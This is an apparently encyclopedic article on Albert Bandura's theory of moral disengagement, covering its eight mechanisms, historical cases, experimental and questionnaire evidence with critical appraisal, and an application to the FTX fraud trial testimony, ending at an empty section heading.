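# Moral disengagement: Bandura's theory of how people switch off self-condemnation

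## How self-condemnation restrains people, and eight ways it is switched off

In social psychology, moral disengagement means avoiding self-condemnation for a harmful act without giving up the moral standards it violates. Someone who does this still believes that killing or stealing is wrong, but has come to see their own act as a duty, as somebody else's decision, as harmless, or as what the victim deserved.

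Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, set out the idea in 1986 in *Social Foundations of Thought and Action*, within a general theory of how people govern their own behaviour. He applied it to political violence in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism* (1990) and to harmful conduct in general in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), with cases ranging from Nazi camps to cigarette advertising. A later book, *Moral Disengagement* (2016), extends the analysis to whole industries, with chapters on entertainment, guns and corporations, and also covers the death penalty, terrorism and the environment. The core of the theory changed little in its first decade or so; the 1999 article reprints the diagram of mechanisms from 1986.

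### From standard to restraint

Bandura thought that psychologists of morality had spent too much effort on how people reason about dilemmas and too little on what people do. He wanted to explain how holding a standard leads to acting on it. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes three steps. People monitor what they are doing, judge it against their standards and the circumstances, and then react to themselves, with self-respect if the act meets the standard and with guilt if it does not. Bandura called these reactions self-sanctions. They restrain people because people can foresee them. For example, a shop assistant who thinks of pocketing a customer's change hands it over because they expect to feel like a thief if they keep it.

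Self-sanctions can also push people to do good. Bandura distinguishes an inhibitive side of morality, the power to refrain from cruelty, from a proactive side, in which people base so much of their self-worth on humane convictions that they would reproach themselves for failing to act.

Bandura and colleagues argue that something has to trigger self-sanctions, and they reject the idea that conscience constantly monitors everything a person does. Roughly, the person must see the act as wrong, as their own, as harmful, and as done to someone who matters. If one of these is missing, the person keeps the standard but feels no guilt. Bandura uses this to explain why the same person, with the same standards, can behave decently in one setting and brutally in another. He points out that armies turn civilians into dedicated fighters by changing how they see killing, without altering their personalities,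 aggressive drives or moral standards.

People can disengage at four points, one for each of the four conditions: the act, their responsibility for it, its consequences and its victims. Bandura groups eight mechanisms under these points.

### Redescribing the act

In Bandura's view, people do not ordinarily do harm until they have persuaded themselves that it is right. In moral justification, they tell themselves that the act serves a worthy purpose, such as defending the country or carrying out God's will. They feel no guilt because the act now looks like something their moral standards demand. The most detailed example, in the 1990 chapter, is Sergeant York, a devout Christian who registered as a conscientious objector in the First World War and lost his appeals. His battalion commander argued from the Bible that a Christian may sometimes fight and kill. York agreed after praying for a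 long time on a mountainside, and he went on to become one of the most celebrated American soldiers of the war.

York is an awkward example, though, because he heard arguments from a text whose authority he accepted, thought about them at length and changed his mind, as someone reasoning honestly about morality might. Bandura concedes in the same chapter that reformers use moral reframing to fight inhumane conditions. So finding that someone has a moral justification for a harmful act does not show that the justification is bad.

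Euphemistic labelling makes harm easier to accept by giving it a milder name. A person who would balk at saying "we killed civilians" can say "collateral damage", which calls up no picture of anybody dying. Bandura's examples include bomber crews "servicing the target" and the nuclear industry calling an explosion an "energetic disassembly". Leaving the agent out of a sentence can have the same effect, because it makes harm look like the work of nameless forces. Sometimes the speaker attributes the action to an object, as when a driver told police that a telephone pole had been approaching and had struck his car as he tried to swerve.

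In advantageous comparison, a person compares a harmful act with something worse, which makes the harm seem trivial or the act even kind. Defenders of the American war in Vietnam played down its destruction by comparing it with the Communist enslavement they said the war was saving the population from. Advocates of violence also draw comparisons from history, often noting that French and American democracy began in violent revolt.

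Bandura considers these three mechanisms together the most powerful group. An official who shifts responsibility to a superior only escapes guilt, while one who believes the act is noble also earns self-approval for carrying it out, so the reactions that should have restrained the official become a reward. Such people work hard to become good at the harmful task and take pride in it. In the 1999 article, Bandura bases the ranking on the argument above and offers no measurements comparing these three mechanisms with the others.

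### The warning about utilitarian calculation

Advantageous comparison often relies on utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by the suffering it causes and prevents. Justifying violence this way requires two judgements: that peaceful means will not work, and that violence will prevent more suffering than it inflicts. Bandura mostly accepts the method but doubts the estimates it relies on, because the second judgement depends on a forecast of what the enemy would otherwise do, and people are bad at forecasting.

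People can use a small threat to justify almost anything if they assume it will grow, as believers in the "domino effect" assumed about the spread of communism. Analogies can mislead too. Bandura cites research by Thomas Gilovich in which people judged how the United States should respond to a totalitarian threat against a small country. They favoured intervention more when the description recalled Munich, a symbol of appeasing Hitler, than when it recalled Vietnam.

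People should judge how grave a threat is before choosing how to respond, but Bandura writes that "preference for violent options often biases judgment of gravity". Someone who already wants to strike tends to see the danger as grave, then cites it as the reason for striking. In the 1990 chapter, he applies the same warning to democracies that answer terrorism with force. He accepts that a grave threat can justify violent defence, but calls this criterion "fine in principle" and slippery in practice.

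This suggests asking, in any disputed case, whether the person estimated the threat before or after deciding what they wanted to do about it. The answer affects how much to trust the estimate, but it can't prove the estimate wrong, because an estimate reached for bad reasons may still be correct.

### Obscuring one's own part

In displacement of responsibility, people treat what they did as an authority's decision. They usually say they were carrying out orders, as Nazi prison commandants and their staffs did. People feel guilt for acts they regard as their own, so those who see themselves as an authority's instrument feel little. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, for example, the experimenter told participants that he took full responsibility.

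Real superiors rarely accept responsibility so openly. Bandura describes how they hint, avoid asking obvious questions and arrange not to know. During the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran, a secretary of state told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." If the harmful practice becomes public, the people at the top call it an isolated incident or blame an overzealous subordinate. Subordinates still need some sense of responsibility, because anyone who disowned all of it would work only under supervision. A harmful organization therefore depends on people who feel strongly responsible to their superiors but hardly at all responsible for the effects of their work.

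In diffusion of responsibility, many people share the burden, so no authority has to take it over. Each can think "I only did my bit" or "we all decided". Division of labour has this effect because each part of the job looks harmless and people focus on doing their part efficiently. Bandura's example is a prison guard who helped to execute convicts in a gas chamber by strapping their legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," he explained. "I wasn't the executioner."

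### Consequences and victims

Minimizing consequences means ignoring the harm, playing it down or disputing the evidence for it. People who see no harm have nothing to feel guilty about. For years the tobacco industry disputed that nicotine is addictive and that smoking is a major cause of lung cancer, while its products killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, according to figures Bandura cites. Physical distance makes harm easier to ignore. Bandura guesses that one photograph of a girl burned by napalm in Vietnam did more to turn Americans against the war than countless written reports. He also says that people in the middle of a chain of command can switch off self-condemnation most easily, since they neither make the decision nor see the result.

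Dehumanization weakens sympathy. People find it hard to hurt someone whose feelings seem like their own, because they share some of that person's distress. Greek torturers called their victims "worms". Bandura also retells an incident from the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi, in which someone asked a Nazi camp commandant why his side went to such lengths to degrade prisoners it was going to kill anyway. The commandant answered that degrading them made the work less distressing for the men who operated the gas chambers. If the report is accurate, it is unusual evidence, because a perpetrator is describing dehumanization as a deliberate technique.

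With attribution of blame, the person holds the victims or the circumstances responsible, as in "they forced us to". In any long conflict, a person can pick out some act by the other side as the start. In a case from the 1990 chapter, the Irish Republican Army planted a bomb that killed and maimed families at a war memorial ceremony, then blamed the British army for setting it off early with an electronic scanner. The government replied that no scanner had been used. Blaming others can also leave the aggressor feeling righteous, so redescribing the act is not quite the only way to gain self-approval.

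### Frank Terpil and his suppliers

People use several mechanisms at once. Bandura's fullest example is Frank Terpil, an American who fell out of favor at the Central Intelligence Agency and then sold weapons, assassination devices and torture equipment to despots, including Idi Amin of Uganda. Terpil called his business Intercontinental Technology and said that it met "consumer needs". When an interviewer asked whether he had qualms about Amin, he compared himself with the staff of Dow Chemical, saying he doubted that they felt any more responsible for their napalm than he did for his equipment. He avoided learning what his customers did with the goods, saying, "I don't ever want to know that." He also said that he could not have been in the business if he had thought about the consequences all the time, and that "you have to blank it off."

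Terpil's last remark is the best evidence in the case. Much of what he said could be an excuse he found afterwards, but here he reports that he avoided thinking about the victims because thinking about them would have stopped him. That is very close to the process Bandura's theory describes, though it is still one man's account of himself, given after the event.

Bandura argues that nobody, Terpil included, can literally lie to themselves, because they would have to both know the truth and not know it. But people can suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. Others believe justifications they get from leaders they trust. A person can sincerely believe their own defence and still be morally disengaged, so sincerity is a poor test. To tell disengagement from honest justification, an observer has to look at how the person came to hold the belief, and especially at which questions they did not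 ask.

Terpil also needed a lot of help, most of it from respectable people. Some made the weapons, some stored them and some shipped them. Others obtained export licences, or the false end-user certificates that got arms into embargoed countries. Former diplomats and intelligence officers supplied contacts. Even the CBS news programme *60 Minutes* paid an intermediary $12,000 for an interview with Terpil after he had jumped bail. Bandura concludes that large harms require many decent people who each do a little of the work. He finds the same pattern in tobacco, where chemists helped the body absorb nicotine faster and film actors were paid to smoke on screen.

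The division of labour in the arms trade is well documented, but the contributors' state of mind is less so. Bandura writes that they saw themselves as legitimate practitioners of their trades, but he quotes none of Terpil's suppliers. Whoever obtained the false certificates presumably knew what they were for.

### Gradual disengagement

Considerate people turn cruel gradually. They begin with milder acts that cause a discomfort they can tolerate, and as repetition reduces the discomfort, they go on to harsher ones. The guard who strapped convicts' legs took part in 126 executions. In the early days he would think about an execution when he got home, and then the thought would go away. "And then, at last," he said, "it was just another job." Bandura finds a similar progression in Ehud Sprinzak's research on terrorists, who tend to start by campaigning to change particular policies. They fail,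 clash with the police, lose faith in the whole system and end up trying to destroy it.

Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, adds that the process changes the person, who may not notice it. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of moral disengagement, which requires the person to keep the old standard. By the 126th execution, the guard may have stopped believing that what he did was wrong. He may never have believed it was wrong, since many people regard execution as a just punishment. His early brooding at home suggests some conflict, but we cannot tell from a few remarks to a newspaper which standard he held, or when.

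### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

Bandura complains that psychologists dwell on how easily people turn cruel but neglect the people who refuse. His main example of refusal is Hugh Thompson, a young helicopter pilot at the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where an American platoon under Lieutenant William Calley killed 500 women, children and elderly men. Thompson arrived during the killing. He spotted an injured girl, marked the place with smoke and radioed for help, then watched a soldier shoot her. He saw soldiers firing into bodies in a ditch.

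The sight of a frightened mother holding a baby, with another child clinging to her leg, moved Thompson to act. He told an officer to help him remove the surviving villagers, and the officer answered that the only help they would get was a hand grenade. Thompson put his helicopter in the line of fire and ordered his gunner to shoot the approaching Americans if they tried to harm the villagers. He and the crews of other helicopters flew the remaining dozen to safety. He then went back to the ditch and rescued a two-year-old boy, who he said was about the same age as his own son at home.

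Bandura regards this as proactive morality, which reverses each point of disengagement. Thompson took responsibility, kept the suffering in view and saw the villagers as people like his own family. Bandura also writes that people who act this way refuse to let valued ends justify destructive means, but this description fits Thompson badly, because he was ready to have fellow soldiers shot to save villagers. That has the form of a moral justification, though few people would call it disengagement. The facts of the case distinguish him from Calley's men. He could see the threat to the villagers rather than having to predict it, and he put himself at risk to stop it.

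### The earlier account of Sykes and Matza

Much of this was in print three decades before Bandura's 1986 book. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, the sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957) asked why juvenile delinquents break laws they believe in. They argued that many delinquents feel guilt or shame, admire honest people, and have rules against stealing from friends or vandalizing a church of their own faith. They therefore disagreed with a leading school of sociologists, which held that delinquents belong to a subculture whose values invert society's. They concluded that young offenders accept society's norms and neutralize them with five techniques. Like Bandura, they thought these justifications come before the act and make it possible.

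Ribeaud and Eisner (2010) compared the two lists in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?* and judged that they broadly correspond. The table follows their matching and includes Sykes and Matza's slogan for each technique.

| Point of disengagement | Bandura | Sykes and Matza |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification, euphemistic labelling, advantageous comparison | Appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself") |
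| Responsibility | Displacement and diffusion of responsibility | Denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it") |
| Consequences | Minimizing consequences | Denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody") |
| Victims | Dehumanization, attribution of blame | Denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them") |
| No counterpart | | Condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me") |

Bandura's list leaves out condemning the condemners, in which the delinquent changes the subject to corrupt police or unfair teachers. Sykes and Matza don't include anything like advantageous comparison, and they leave euphemism implicit. The higher loyalties they describe are to a gang, a sibling or a friend, whereas Bandura's moral justification can invoke any worthy purpose. The two lists match less closely on victims than the table suggests, because Sykes and Matza describe victims as deserving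 harm or out of sight, but not as less than human.

The two accounts also differ in how people regard their conduct once they have excused it. The delinquent in Sykes and Matza finds the offence "acceptable" if not "right", whereas Bandura's fighters and functionaries can be proud of what they do.

Sykes and Matza are clearer than Bandura about what makes an excuse a bad one. Criminal law already allows defences such as necessity, insanity and self-defence. They argue that delinquents unknowingly extend these defences to cases where neither the legal system nor society at large would accept them. This standard doesn't depend on the offender's own judgment, though in an unjust society it would count against dissenters. Bandura offers no equivalent. He starts from conduct he already calls inhumane and asks how people managed to live with it. That is reasonable for death camps and torture chambers,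 but it helps much less when people disagree about whether an act is wrong.

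## What experiments and questionnaires show

Historical cases don't show whether an excuse caused the harm or merely accompanied it. Psychologists have tried to settle this with experiments in which they change one condition, such as who is responsible, and see whether people become harsher. They have also used questionnaires to measure how readily people accept excuses, and compared the answers with how those people behave.

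### Experiments with electric shocks

Bandura, Underwood and Fromson published the best-known experiment in 1975. As Bandura describes it, participants acted as supervisors of a group of problem solvers and chose ten times how strong a shock to give the group for performing badly. No one received any shocks, but the supervisors did not know that. Some supervisors set the level personally and others set it jointly as a team. The experimenters also described the problem solvers in humanizing terms, in animal-like terms, or neutrally.

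Supervisors gave stronger shocks when they decided as a group, and stronger shocks to people they had heard described as animal-like than to people described as human. They punished much more harshly when both conditions were present. The experimenters also varied whether punishment worked. Even when shocks reliably improved performance, supervisors avoided using strong ones on people described as human. When shocks usually made performance worse, supervisors sharply increased them for dehumanized people. Bandura argued that they took each failure as further proof that the group deserved punishment.

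Because the experiment varied these conditions at random, it is good evidence that shared responsibility and degrading descriptions lead to harsher treatment. The reason the descriptions have this effect is less clear. Calling people animals denies their human qualities, but it also makes them sound unpleasant, and supervisors may have punished them out of dislike.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, fewer participants obeyed fully when they could see the victim suffer. An experimenter ordered them to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the victim was in another room and participants could not hear his voice, 65% went all the way to the strongest shock. This fell slightly, to 62.5%, when they could hear his protests, then to 40% when he sat in the same room and to 30% when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. Bandura and colleagues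 point out that participants also largely ignored or evaded orders to raise the shocks when the experimenter was not in the room with them.

Milgram's results fit the idea that people restrain themselves less when they cannot see the harm they cause. But they also fit the simpler explanation that hurting someone at close range is upsetting, whatever a person believes about right and wrong.

In 1996, Bandura and colleagues admitted a general weakness in the experiments. Experimenters had changed the conditions that should produce disengagement and had watched people become crueller, but they had "presumed rather than assessed" that self-exoneration connected the two, because nobody had a measure of it. In the 1975 experiment, supervisors who were personally responsible for punishing humanized people rarely justified punishment, while those who shared responsibility for punishing dehumanized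 people often did. The supervisors who made excuses also gave harsher shocks. However, Bandura presents their remarks as reactions to the punitive role, so they could have thought of the excuses after giving the shocks.

### The Moral Disengagement Scale

Bandura and colleagues wrote the Moral Disengagement Scale and gave it to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 at four schools near Rome. The pupils rated their agreement with 32 statements on a three-point scale, with four statements for each mechanism. One statement for euphemistic labelling was "Slapping and shoving someone is just a way of joking", and one for dehumanization was "Some people deserve to be treated like animals". The researchers also asked the pupils and their mothers, teachers and classmates how the pupils behaved.

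Pupils who accepted more of the excuses reported more delinquency, such as theft, cheating and truancy. The researchers added up the answers for each of the four points of disengagement and correlated each total with behaviour. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Point of disengagement | Number of statements | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
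|---|---|---|---|
| The act | 12 | .42 | .34 |
| Responsibility | 8 | .19 | .16 |
| Consequences | 4 | .21 | .15 |
| Victims | 8 | .39 | .33 |

Bandura and colleagues conclude that redescribing the act and degrading or blaming the victim do most to release harmful behaviour. This gives only limited support to Bandura's view that redescribing the act is the most powerful kind of disengagement. The correlations for victims are almost as high, even though they come from fewer statements and longer sets usually give more reliable scores. The figure for consequences may be low partly because it is based on only four statements.

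That can't explain the low figure for responsibility, which has as many statements as the victims category, but the wording might. Most of the responsibility statements are about whether it is fair to blame other children. One, for example, excuses individual gang members from blame for what their gang does, and a well-behaved pupil with a strong sense of fairness could agree with it. Also, the four statements for displacement of responsibility mention bad living conditions, lack of discipline and pressure from friends, but none mentions an authority giving orders, which is the core of Bandura's definition.

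### What the total effect of .45 means

The researchers then tested a model in which disengagement leads to delinquency both directly and by making pupils less kind, less prone to guilt, and more irritable and resentful. They report a direct effect of .20, an indirect effect of .23 and a total of .45, although the first two add up to .43. If the model is right, pupils who score one standard deviation higher on disengagement will score a little under half a standard deviation higher on delinquency.

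This total effect is weaker evidence of causation than its name suggests. Disengagement is the model's only starting point, so the total effect is essentially the ordinary correlation between disengagement and self-reported delinquency, which was also .45 among the junior high school pupils used for the model. The model divides this correlation among several routes but cannot show that disengagement came first, because the researchers measured everything at about the same time. They also tested two rival models, which fitted the data much worse, but both began with an irritable, resentful temperament and neither allowed delinquency to cause disengagement.

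Bandura and colleagues advise some caution for this reason. They cite the earlier experiments to support their view of the direction of causation, but those experiments did not measure self-exoneration. The experiments can show that certain conditions cause cruelty, and the questionnaire can show that people who accept excuses behave worse. Connecting these findings requires an assumption about what happened in the participants' minds.

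In these data, reduced guilt, which is central to the theory, seems to explain little of the relationship between disengagement and delinquency. Disengagement correlated only −.18 with anticipated guilt, and guilt correlated −.25 with delinquency. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of .05 for the part of the relationship explained by guilt, or a tenth of the total. Children may be poor at reporting how guilty they would feel. If they aren't, most of the relationship must have another explanation.

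The correlation between disengagement and delinquency was .45 when pupils reported the delinquency and .27 when their mothers did. Mothers don't see everything, so their reports probably understate the link. The pupils' own reports may overstate it, since a child who is frank about accepting excuses may also be frank about stealing.

### Later studies of young people and employees

Many more questionnaire studies have followed. In *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth* (2014), Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel combined 27 samples with 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18 and found an average correlation of .28 between disengagement and aggression (95% confidence interval .23 to .32). Squaring .28 gives about .08, so differences in disengagement account for about 8% of the differences in aggression. The correlation was higher among adolescents than among children, and higher when both measures came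 from the same source, as the Rome data would suggest.

Two larger reviews had similar results. *A meta‐analysis of the relationship between moral disengagement and bullying roles* (Killer, Bussey and colleagues, 2019) found a positive relationship between moral disengagement and bullying across 47 samples and 43,809 young people. *Moral disengagement in youth* (Luo and Bussey, 2023) covered 157 studies and 118,501 participants and found that disengagement was associated with transgressive behaviour. There is now little doubt that the relationship exists, but more studies of the same kind would not show what causes it.

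Ogunfowora and co-authors (2021) combined studies of disengagement among adults at work. Employees who disengaged more also committed more misconduct, helped colleagues less and performed worse. Disengagement predicted outcomes beyond what narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits could explain, so the scale is less likely to be just another test for an unpleasant personality. Another meta-analysis, *Do ethics matter?*, reports a correlation of −.34 between disengagement and voluntary helpfulness at work. This estimate calls for caution because the same analysis contains correlations of nearly .90 for some other moral traits, which are implausibly high for separate psychological measures.

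### One tendency or eight?

Bandura and colleagues used factor analysis to look for groups of statements that people in the Rome data tended to answer in similar ways. Although Bandura describes eight mechanisms, they found only one group, which explained 16.2% of the variation in the answers. They therefore added all 32 answers into a single score. The score had an alpha of .82, where alpha measures how closely related the answers to a set of statements are and has a maximum of 1.

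An alpha of .82 is respectable, but alpha depends on the number of statements as well as on how closely they are related. With 32 statements, an average correlation of only about .12 between them produces an alpha that high. So the two figures are compatible. The pupils had a weak general tendency to accept excuses, but their answers to any particular statement depended mostly on other things.

Bandura and colleagues say that the mechanisms work together, which would explain the single factor. But a single factor doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same. If they were, those concerning victims and those concerning responsibility should predict delinquency about equally well, but the victim mechanisms predict it twice as well. Ogunfowora and co-authors also found differences in the workplace, where euphemistic labelling was more strongly related to misconduct than moral justification or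 diffusion of responsibility were, though they warn that few studies were available for this comparison. The result still fits poorly with Bandura's view that moral justification plays a leading role.

A total score on the questionnaire may be good enough to predict who is likely to misbehave, but it is a poor guide to how a particular person came to do harm. Someone who believes that orders excuse everything could get the same total as someone who despises the victims. The questionnaire's statements also concern school fights and bicycles taken without permission, so researchers who study soldiers or executives need different ones.

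### Disengagement or a laxer standard?

Moral disengagement requires a person to hold a standard but avoid applying it. The questionnaire measures whether people accept an excuse, but not whether they hold the standard. A pupil who agrees that "It is alright to fight to protect your friends" may have argued themselves out of a rule against fighting, or may never have believed in one, like most adults who accept a right to defend others. One euphemistic labelling statement is that it is not bad to "get high" once in a while, which many people would regard as a harmless opinion about drugs.

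Moral disengagement and a lack of moral objection lead to many of the same predictions. A child who sees nothing wrong with stealing will accept excuses for theft, expect little guilt and steal more often. A child who thinks stealing is wrong but is good at finding exceptions will do the same.

Someone who has no objection to an act should not feel guilty after doing it, whereas someone who suspended an objection might feel guilty once the excuse stops convincing them. Ogunfowora and co-authors found that employees who disengaged more expected less guilt before misconduct but reported more guilt and shame after it. This is the best available evidence that at least some of them kept their standards, but it is not conclusive. Shame can come from getting caught, and people who disengage more also misbehave more, so they have more to feel guilty about. Even so, a person who saw nothing wrong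 with the act would have no reason for guilt, however often they did it.

The same finding is a problem for Bandura's theory. If excuses switch off self-condemnation, they seem to do so only temporarily, at least for workplace misconduct.

### Whether the excuse comes first

In Bandura's theory, disengagement makes the harmful act possible, so it must come first. A questionnaire completed after years of misbehaviour cannot establish that order, because pupils who have often stolen have a good reason to decide afterwards that stealing is not very serious.

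Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, argue that people disengage before an unethical act to make it easier, and again when they learn the consequences and need to cope with guilt or shame. This might also explain why guilt and disengagement go together after misconduct, since guilty people would have the most use for an excuse. The proposal is theoretical, and a researcher would need to measure excuses at several moments to test it.

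In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) asked some participants to imagine pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10. These participants then rated the stranger as less capable of thought and feeling than participants who had not imagined the harm did (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). Nobody had hurt anyone yet, which supports the idea that dehumanization can precede the act. But people can start to dehumanize a victim as soon as they consider harming them for gain, so a correlation between dehumanizing people and being willing to hurt them partly reflects the willingness coming first.

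### People who think violence is right

This experiment was part of a broader challenge by Rai and colleagues to Bandura's assumption that people have inhibitions against harming others and must get around them. They argue that many violent people, such as a man who avenges his murdered wife, feel they are doing the right thing. Such people want their victims to be fully human, because only a human being can deserve punishment and understand it. Rai and colleagues therefore predicted that dehumanization would increase violence for gain but not violence that people consider morally deserved.

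In one experiment, 363 participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or to punish him for recruiting poor young women into prostitution. Some read a humanizing description of the stranger as "John", who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure, while others read only about "a man". On a seven-point scale, willingness to break the thumb for money averaged 4.64 for "a man" and 3.90 for John. Willingness to do it as punishment hardly differed, averaging 4.04 for "a man" and 4.13 for John.

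The results followed the predicted pattern, but the test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .086). The surveys provide somewhat stronger evidence. People who attributed less mental life to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them, while views of the mental life of murderers and enemy soldiers were unrelated to support for killing them. In another experiment, participants who imagined punishing a cruel stranger who was asleep attributed more humanity to the stranger than those who did not. All of these studies measured attitudes and imagined acts among Americans recruited online.

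Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, defend the older view. They combined 120 studies, with 128,022 participants in total, and found a correlation of .35 between dehumanization and support for violence. To check whether dehumanization is just strong dislike, they entered both into one analysis. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence (.30), but dislike no longer did (.04). This was an easy test to pass because most of the older studies had measured dislike only as cold feelings. They therefore ran new surveys in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India and the Palestinian diaspora that measured anger, disgust and hatred, and found that dehumanization was still related to support for violence separately from these feelings. In an experiment with 753 Americans, they also found that dehumanization can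 increase support for violence.

The disagreement comes partly from how dehumanization was measured. Rai and colleagues asked whether victims can plan, suffer and love. In many of the studies that Landry and colleagues combined, participants placed a group on a picture of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright human. Someone could believe that terrorists plan and suffer like anyone else and still place them near the apes. But the two sides also conflict directly, because Landry and colleagues found the strongest relationship between dehumanization and support for violence when the targets were wartime enemies or people who had broken moral norms, and Rai and colleagues expect no relationship for these targets. On present evidence, it is hard to maintain that dehumanization plays no part in violence that people consider righteous, although Landry and colleagues acknowledge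 that they measured support for violence and not violence itself.

Even if they are right about dehumanization, the broader challenge remains. Bandura can classify the avenging husband's belief as a moral justification, but Rai and colleagues would say the husband had no self-condemnation to switch off. The questionnaire can't distinguish the two cases, because a pupil who thinks it right to beat someone for insulting their family gets the same score whether that belief is an excuse or a sincere code of honour.

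### Reducing disengagement

The experiments that produced disengagement also provide the most direct evidence on how to reduce it. In the 1975 study, supervisors who were personally responsible and saw the problem solvers as human restrained themselves, and most of Milgram's participants refused to go on when the victim was close to them. Bandura thinks psychologists have paid too little attention to these findings of restraint. Organizations could apply them by making named people responsible for decisions and having them meet the people affected, though short laboratory sessions can't show how long the effect would last.

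In workplace research, Ogunfowora and co-authors found that abusive supervision and office politics were strongly associated with more disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment were only weakly associated with less. If these relationships are causal, removing an abusive manager would help more than appointing an inspiring one. Luo and Bussey identify empathy and parental monitoring as factors that may weaken disengagement among young people. But empathy may have little effect on people who believe their victims deserve to suffer. In the thumb-breaking experiment, learning a few human details about John made participants less willing to hurt him for money but no less willing to punish him.

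## Two applications to corporate conduct: FTX and environmental harm

Witnesses in criminal trials sometimes describe how they came to do something they once condemned, a change that experiments and questionnaires rarely follow people long enough to show. In October 2023 Caroline Ellison, the former head of the trading firm Alameda Research, told a New York jury that Sam Bankman-Fried's utilitarianism had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal" over time.

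### The fraud

Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also controlled Alameda. Under FTX's terms of service, customers owned the assets they deposited. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts* summarizes her testimony that Alameda obtained about $14 billion of these assets, some of which it later repaid, and spent the money on trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to its own lenders. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay.

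A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026) lists a petition to the Supreme Court as pending in late October.

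### Which mechanisms fit Ellison's testimony

There seems to be no published study that applies Bandura's theory to FTX, so any match has to come from the testimony itself.

Of Bandura's mechanisms, moral justification fits the FTX case best. Ellison said Bankman-Fried rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. Bankman-Fried had also said publicly that he meant to give his fortune away. By that rule, a lie that protects the fortune can look like a duty. This reasoning depends on predicting that the money will survive and do good, which is the kind of estimate Bandura warned about.

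There is some evidence of displacement of responsibility. Ellison ran much of Alameda's daily business but testified that Bankman-Fried kept authority over major decisions. When she prepared alternative balance sheets for lenders, he chose one that concealed roughly $10 billion borrowed from customers. This establishes who was in charge, but displacement also requires that she felt less responsible because he was in charge, and that is harder to find in what she said.

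Her account fits gradual disengagement too. She told the jury that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets or take customers' money, but that she became more comfortable with it over time.

There is little or no evidence for most of the other mechanisms. Ellison did not describe the customers as less than human or as deserving their losses, and advantageous comparison seems absent. Several insiders knew about the borrowing, which would allow diffusion of responsibility, but people can know that others are involved without feeling less responsible. The debt also appeared under bland accounting names, though nobody has shown that the names made anyone feel better.

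Whether Bankman-Fried minimized consequences is less clear. He argued on appeal that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually have been made whole, but this counts as minimizing consequences only if he believed it while moving the money. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports the judges' reply that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it. Because his belief made no legal difference, the court did not need to decide whether he held it.

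### Did anyone at FTX still think it was wrong?

Ellison had pleaded guilty and was testifying under a cooperation agreement, so she had good reason to blame Bankman-Fried for her conduct. She later received a two-year sentence. Her testimony to the jury that his philosophy changed her could itself be displacement of responsibility after the fact. But she also admitted misleading lenders, employees and the public, and prosecutors could have proved the fraud without her remark about utilitarianism.

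Even if she was truthful, the remark is ambiguous. Bankman-Fried may have persuaded her that there is nothing wrong with stealing for a good enough purpose. In that case she changed her standard and had no self-condemnation to avoid. But she also testified that when FTX collapsed she felt relieved at not having to lie any more. People who have stopped minding lies don't usually feel that relief. Most likely she kept at least some of her old standard, and the excuse only partly worked.

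Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, is harder to fit to the theory. According to the archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts*, he said he knew he was acting wrongly when he helped alter revenue figures in December 2021. He suspected improper borrowing by June 2022, and in September he learned that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX, much of it customers' money. He said he refused a request to backdate certain transfers but admitted backdating other entries. Singh was drawn in gradually, as Bandura would expect, but by his own account he knew at the time that at least part of it was wrong. Like Ellison, he was a cooperating witness, and a contrite witness may exaggerate how clearly he saw things.

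Bankman-Fried is the hardest to classify. Days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was not all of it. If the ethics was a front, concern for humanity did not help him live with taking the money, so moral justification does not explain what he did. If he was a sincere utilitarian of the kind Ellison described, he had no rule against stealing that he needed to get around. He may have thought he was doing what his standard required, even if he had calculated badly. Moral disengagement fits only if he believed that stealing was wrong and used the greater good to justify it to himself.

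Bankman-Fried's testimony doesn't help settle the question. In the archive's *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct (Part 2)*, he denied fraud, admitted failures of risk management and said that an $8 billion balance had surprised him. The jury did not believe him, but its guilty verdict doesn't show what he told himself about his conduct.

### Normalisation of deviance and moral licensing

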